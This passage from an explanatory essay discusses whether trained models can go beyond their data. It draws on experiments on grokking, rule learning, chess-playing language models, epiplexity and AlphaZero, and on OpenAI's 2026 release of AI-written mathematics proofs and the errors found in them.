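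The models in these reversal experiments are now old. A newer model that writes out relevant facts before answering can put the forward sentence in its context and then reverse it. It still has to retrieve that sentence first, which is hard if the question mentions only Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

Fine-tuned models therefore stated the bias of a coin, which their data did not entail, and failed to name the director of a film, which their data did entail if we read them as assertions. A model's conclusions can include things its data do not entail and leave out things they do. We need an inductive bias to explain the first result, and it also helps explain the second, because changing the training objective changed which consequences the model could produce.

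### Rules from partial tables

*Connecting the Dots* provided nearly complete tables for its functions. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30 per cent of a table and then worked out from its parameters how it filled in the rest. The table covered addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7, and had 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. At first the network fitted only the entries it had seen. After much more training, it also became accurate on the others, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

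The method they recovered works like a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each number as an angle, and combines the sines and cosines of two angles to get those of their sum. Passing the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. The cosine is largest when c is the correct remainder.

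This is strong evidence that the trained network was not looking up stored answers, since the same calculation works for every pair. But the entries in the training set do not entail the rest of the table. If someone had filled in the hidden part by a different rule, the network would have learned the same calculation from the same examples and given wrong answers. The training procedure also penalised large parameters, so it favoured some of the many functions that fitted the examples over others.

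Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what leads a network to learn a general rule instead of a shortcut. Each prompt in their task contains three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new triple. With words in place of their arbitrary symbols, the correct continuation is "sun" after "cat dog cat, sun moon" and "moon" after "cat dog dog, sun moon". They trained networks on this task from scratch, most of them with the GPT-2 small architecture.

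To detect the general rule inside a network, the researchers altered its internal state at the third token without changing the tokens themselves. They replaced the average activation pattern for ABA with the one for ABB, or the reverse. The flip rate is how often this changed the answer to the one the other rule would give. A high rate suggests that the network represents the ABA or ABB structure separately from the particular tokens.

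| What they varied | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Near 100% |
| Different patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With only 200 prompts, the networks learned the training set but failed on new prompts. With 100 tokens and two patterns, they generalised to new prompts, but apparently by a statistical shortcut. If training continued long enough, the flip rate rose sharply, much as in grokking.

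They also built a training set that fits two rules. Half of the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could compare the third token with the first two, or it could ignore the first two and check which half the third token came from. Both rules give the same answer on every training prompt, but they give different answers in the test, where the two halves swap roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed that test, whereas those with a much larger vocabulary passed.

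Changes to the architecture made little difference to the flip rate. It stayed at about 90 per cent or higher when Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A plain network without attention reached 100 per cent, though it took about twice as many training steps to become accurate. They conclude that the main driver is the diversity of the data, not the architecture.

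McCoy and colleagues seemed to find the reverse, but the two studies used different tasks and different networks, so both can be right. Li and Webb's result also doesn't mean that the data alone select the rule. When every token is confined to one role, the shortcut fits the training prompts perfectly whether there are 100 tokens or 10,000, so something besides fit led the networks to learn the comparison when there were many tokens. A plausible explanation is that the shortcut then requires learning the group of each of 10,000 tokens, while the comparison stays as simple as before. If so, both architectures share a bias toward simplicity, which comparing them could not reveal.

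The networks were small, and they reproduced only part of what earlier researchers had found in large language models. They had similar components for recognising a pattern but applied the pattern to the new tokens differently. It is unknown how far the findings carry over to models that learn from ordinary text.

### Chess positions that nobody plays

Large commercial models have seen a great deal of chess, including its rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how well they play as positions become less familiar. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

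- familiar openings, each of which had occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of master games;
- positions after ten random moves by each side, none of them in the database;
- positions with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The rules of chess and the position together entail which moves are legal. So a model that has the rules and applies them reliably should produce only legal moves in every position, but the share of illegal moves rose steeply.

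| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all suggested illegal moves in at least 70 per cent of the random placements. All these figures are for the lowest available reasoning setting. Claude's total is partly due to a 1,024-token limit, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers for random placements. Excluding those, its rate is 54.3 per cent.

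Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules may be harder to apply in some positions than in others. In one of their random placements, White's king is in check, which rules out most moves, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 overlooked the check. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison changes both the arrangement of the pieces and how familiar it is. They did not have human players attempt the same positions, or test whether the models would do better if the board were described differently.

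GPT-5 played considerably better when allowed a moderate amount of reasoning. The researchers used a strong chess program to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The average loss fell from about 850 to 299 in the random placements and from about 50 to 12 in the familiar openings.

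Pleiss and colleagues note that the second fall is larger as a percentage and took far fewer tokens of reasoning, and infer that such reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. This is hard to reconcile with the first fall, which is much larger in absolute terms and happened in positions the models had almost certainly never seen. The results fit equally well with the view that reasoning lets a model apply rules it would otherwise neglect, but that harder positions require more of it.

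The experiments did not test GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, or the Gemini and Claude models above their lowest setting, and all the answers were collected by March 2026. The illegal-move rates therefore apply to particular models at particular settings and do not establish a fixed limit on what language models can do.

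## Whether computation can add anything to the data

GPT-5 played chess better when it had more time to reason about a position, although nobody had told it anything more about the game. A well-known argument seems to imply that such gains are impossible. A computer produces a trained model from training data, an algorithm and random numbers. Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. The algorithm is short, and the random numbers are unrelated to the source. So, on this argument, whatever the model contains about the world was already in the data.

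*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts the theorems behind this argument but rejects the conclusion. Whether those two positions are consistent depends on exactly what the theorems prove.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If W can take various values w with probabilities p(w), its entropy H(W) is the average of log₂(1/p(w)). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The mutual information between X and W is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W:

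I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X).

Suppose someone computes Y from X, perhaps with the help of random numbers unrelated to W. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Anyone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y, so X and Y together carry only I(X; W) bits about W. Y alone cannot carry more than X and Y together, so it carries at most I(X; W) bits about W.

We can apply this to two emeralds, with X as the colour of the first and W as the colour of the second. The learner who gave each structure equal weight assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second stone being green at the start, and 2/3 after seeing that the first is green. Her uncertainty about the second colour falls from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, so X carries 0.082 bits of information about W, and no calculation on X can produce more. For the learner who gave each state equal weight, X carries no information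 about W.

The stones are the same in both cases, so the data do not determine the probability distribution over seen and unseen stones together. The inequality limits what anyone can get from the data only once there is such a distribution. It also allows ampliative inference. The first learner assigns probability 2/3 to a green stone, which her observation does not entail, and she stays within the limit. The inequality applies to people too, so if it showed that a trained model contains nothing new, it would show the same of every scientist who reasons from observations.

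The second theorem concerns program length. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x in some fixed universal language. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

because we can print f(x) by running the shortest program for x and then the shortest program for f. The constant c is the cost of joining them. A million decimal digits of π would take about 3.3 million bits to write out, but a short program prints them, so by this measure they contain very little.

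Random numbers complicate the matter, because a network with random parameters has an enormous K before any training. K does not distinguish noise from knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by asking how much a program knows about particular data. As before, I(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p improves the prediction of x, beyond what the learner can already look up. Suppose a program r writes a predictor p, using coin tosses and anything the learner can look up. They prove that, on average,

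I(p : x) ≤ min(|r|, I(r : x)) + c,

where |r| is the length of r. Leonid Levin had proved a similar result in 1984. A lucky run can exceed the limit, but the proof also implies that the chance of exceeding it by k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so ten extra bits turn up less than once in a thousand runs.

None of these quantities depends on how long a calculation takes. Ebtekar and colleagues point this out themselves, remarking that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer.

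### A learner with limited time

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a few seconds. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes longer, and for products of several hundred digits nobody knows a practical method for ordinary computers. Yet the product determines the factors, so revealing them to someone who already has the product adds no information in Shannon's sense.

Finzi and colleagues therefore set a time limit T and consider only programs that can calculate probabilities and draw samples within it. For a random source of data X, they choose the program P that minimises

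|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. If P* is the program with the lowest total, then

- the *epiplexity* of X, written S_T(X), is |P*|;
- the *time-bounded entropy* of X, written H_T(X), is E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Epiplexity measures the regularities that a learner with a given amount of time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what the learner cannot predict. For a series of coin tosses, no program does appreciably better than a short one that gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is one bit per toss. For a series that always alternates between heads and tails, both are small.

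Finzi and colleagues' theorem about creating information concerns unpredictability. Cryptographers believe that there are pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed of k bits into a string of n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is at most k, but its time-bounded entropy for an efficient observer is close to n. So computation can greatly increase what a limited observer finds unpredictable. But these strings have almost no epiplexity, the measure of structure. Finzi and colleagues prove only that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data, if certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This guarantees only a modest amount of structure, and the proof does not identify any such source, so the claim that computation creates structure rests on experiments.

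One of these experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, ran each rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

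| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Each rule is a list of eight outputs, one for each combination of values in three cells, so it takes eight bits to state. Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out and the pattern moves along the row. The models learned this rule quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as training continued. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, and a model that cannot calculate all 48 steps can still learn how these patterns behave.

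A second experiment with rule 54 shows that the extra structure is a substitute for computing time. With little computing power, models that could work out the intermediate rows one at a time did worse than models that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, they suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the eight-bit rule and were applying it. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says more cautiously that computation makes explicit some structure that a limited observer could not reach before. This seems a better description than "creating information", since the first row and the rule already entailed the last row.

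The estimates of epiplexity are also rough. One method, which measures the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss, typically gives figures several times higher than a more rigorous method. The two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order, so such comparisons are more reliable than the absolute amounts.

Learning more structure can help a model with other tasks, but it doesn't always. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information for an observer with unlimited computation. The board-first version was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained on that version were more accurate than the others at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but no better at chess puzzles. Epiplexity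 measures how much a model has learned, but not whether what it learned is relevant to a given task.

### Whether more computing closes the gap

A model can also learn a procedure that its data source never used. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid the first few cells from the models. The models had to infer the hidden cells, which the generating program never had to do because it had generated them. With h cells hidden, the models' remaining uncertainty fell to h bits, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, in which the reader has to work out who the murderer was, although the author can pick the murderer first.

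They add that with unlimited computation there would be no essential gap between deduction and induction. This is true of their experiment because the rule and the probabilities of the hidden cells are fixed. Someone who knows both can run every possible starting row, discard those that give the wrong result, and calculate the probabilities of the rest. The gemmologist knows neither the process that colours emeralds nor how probable each possible process is. Even with unlimited computation, she would find as many functions that fit her observations and predict a blue stone tomorrow as functions that fit them and predict a green one.

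The data processing inequality also still holds as an upper limit. Extra computing time can bring a learner closer to what an observer with unlimited computation could infer about the unseen cases from the same data, but never beyond it.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, learned chess without seeing any human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability. The program uses these estimates to search ahead and choose each move until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs more closely match the moves chosen through search and the final result. After a very large number of games against itself, AlphaZero reached a level no human player can match.

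The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both short. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the random numbers, a short program could reproduce the trained network by running the training again. By the measure K, then, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, because the network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. Under a time limit, having the short program is very different from having the trained network, because the program needs thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to produce the network.

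The rules of chess entail the value of every position, meaning whether White can force a win, Black can, or neither can. In principle, one could work these values out backwards from finished games, but doing so for the opening position would take far too long. AlphaZero does not deduce the values either, except when its search finds a forced win. It estimates them from its own games, and the results of those games do not entail the value of a position that never occurred in them. So AlphaZero needs an inductive bias, even though deduction alone could in principle settle the value of every position.

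The program cannot have rearranged human games, because it had none. But it had the unusual advantage of practising under exactly the rules by which it would later play. If tournament organisers had changed how the knight moves, it could not have predicted the change from its earlier games.

### How a deduction can be informative

Philosophers faced a version of this puzzle before trained networks existed. If the conclusion of a valid argument rules out no possibility that the premises left open, it is hard to see how mathematical proofs can teach us anything. In the 1970s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good explanation the "scandal of deduction".

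His own answer distinguished two kinds of information. *Depth information* counts only the real possibilities that a statement rules out, and deduction never increases it. *Surface information* also takes account of descriptions that look possible until someone analyses them further. For example, it seems possible for a village to have a barber, himself a villager, who shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and no others. But he would then shave himself if and only if he did not, which is a contradiction. Ruling out this description increases our surface information without any new observation. In general we cannot calculate depth information, because no mechanical procedure settles every question of entailment in first-order logic.

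D'Agostino and Floridi objected that on Hintikka's account, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is never informative, although its problems can take impossibly long to solve. A time limit covers those problems too, because it applies whatever makes a calculation long. However, Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for a random source of data, so it does not measure how informative a single theorem is. Epiplexity and Hintikka's surface information share the idea that what someone can learn from a calculation depends on what they have already worked out.

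Novelty and entailment therefore vary independently, and all four combinations occur.

| | Familiar | New when someone first stated it |
|---|---|---|
| The premises entail it | There are infinitely many primes, given the axioms of arithmetic | A theorem that nobody had proved before, given the same axioms |
| The premises do not entail it | The sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has | The comet of 1682 will return around 1758, given its earlier appearances |

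The argument from information theory is that computation adds nothing new to the data because it adds no information about the source. The top right cell shows that this does not follow. The bottom left cell shows the opposite mistake of assuming that a routine forecast must be safe because it contains nothing new.

### AI mathematics in 2026

AI-generated mathematics provides many candidates for the top right cell. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they fall into 372 families of related results, which OpenAI selected as significant after giving the model about 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

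Some of the proofs are also available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. A successful check establishes that the axioms entail the formal statement but, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out, not that the statement is new or important. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version when the article appeared, and human readers have to check the others.

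Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one argument had a sign error and the other two relied on it, and revised fourteen more. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

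Even a formal check can leave doubt about what it has verified. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The fault is therefore probably not fatal, but the check does not verify the written argument. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. This claim is harder to assess because OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof.

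A correct proof refutes the claim that models only copy, provided that no such proof was in the training data, which also needs checking. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't show where its ideas came from. But one new proof would refute the copying claim, and it is very unlikely that every correct result in the October release was already in the training data. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians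 doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. The claim that models only stitch pieces together is harder to refute, because human proofs also combine known steps.

These results are still not successful inductions about the world. The axioms entail a theorem whatever colour emeralds turn out to be, so Lean can check its proof without anyone examining an emerald. No program can check the gemmologist's forecast this evening in the same way. Because proofs can be checked, most of a model's attempts can be wrong. If it proposes a hundred faulty proofs and one sound one, a checker can discard the faulty ones before anybody relies on them. Given unlimited time, a program that tried every string of symbols would find a proof of every provable theorem without having learned anything.

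Since three hours is far too short for such a search, the model must have learned which steps are likely to work. That is an inductive generalisation from earlier mathematics to new problems, and it often succeeded. How often is unclear, because the 372 families are a selection and OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve, although Sutherland has asked it to. Willison (2026) noted the same gap in August, when OpenAI released ten earlier results that had cost less than $2,000 each but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.
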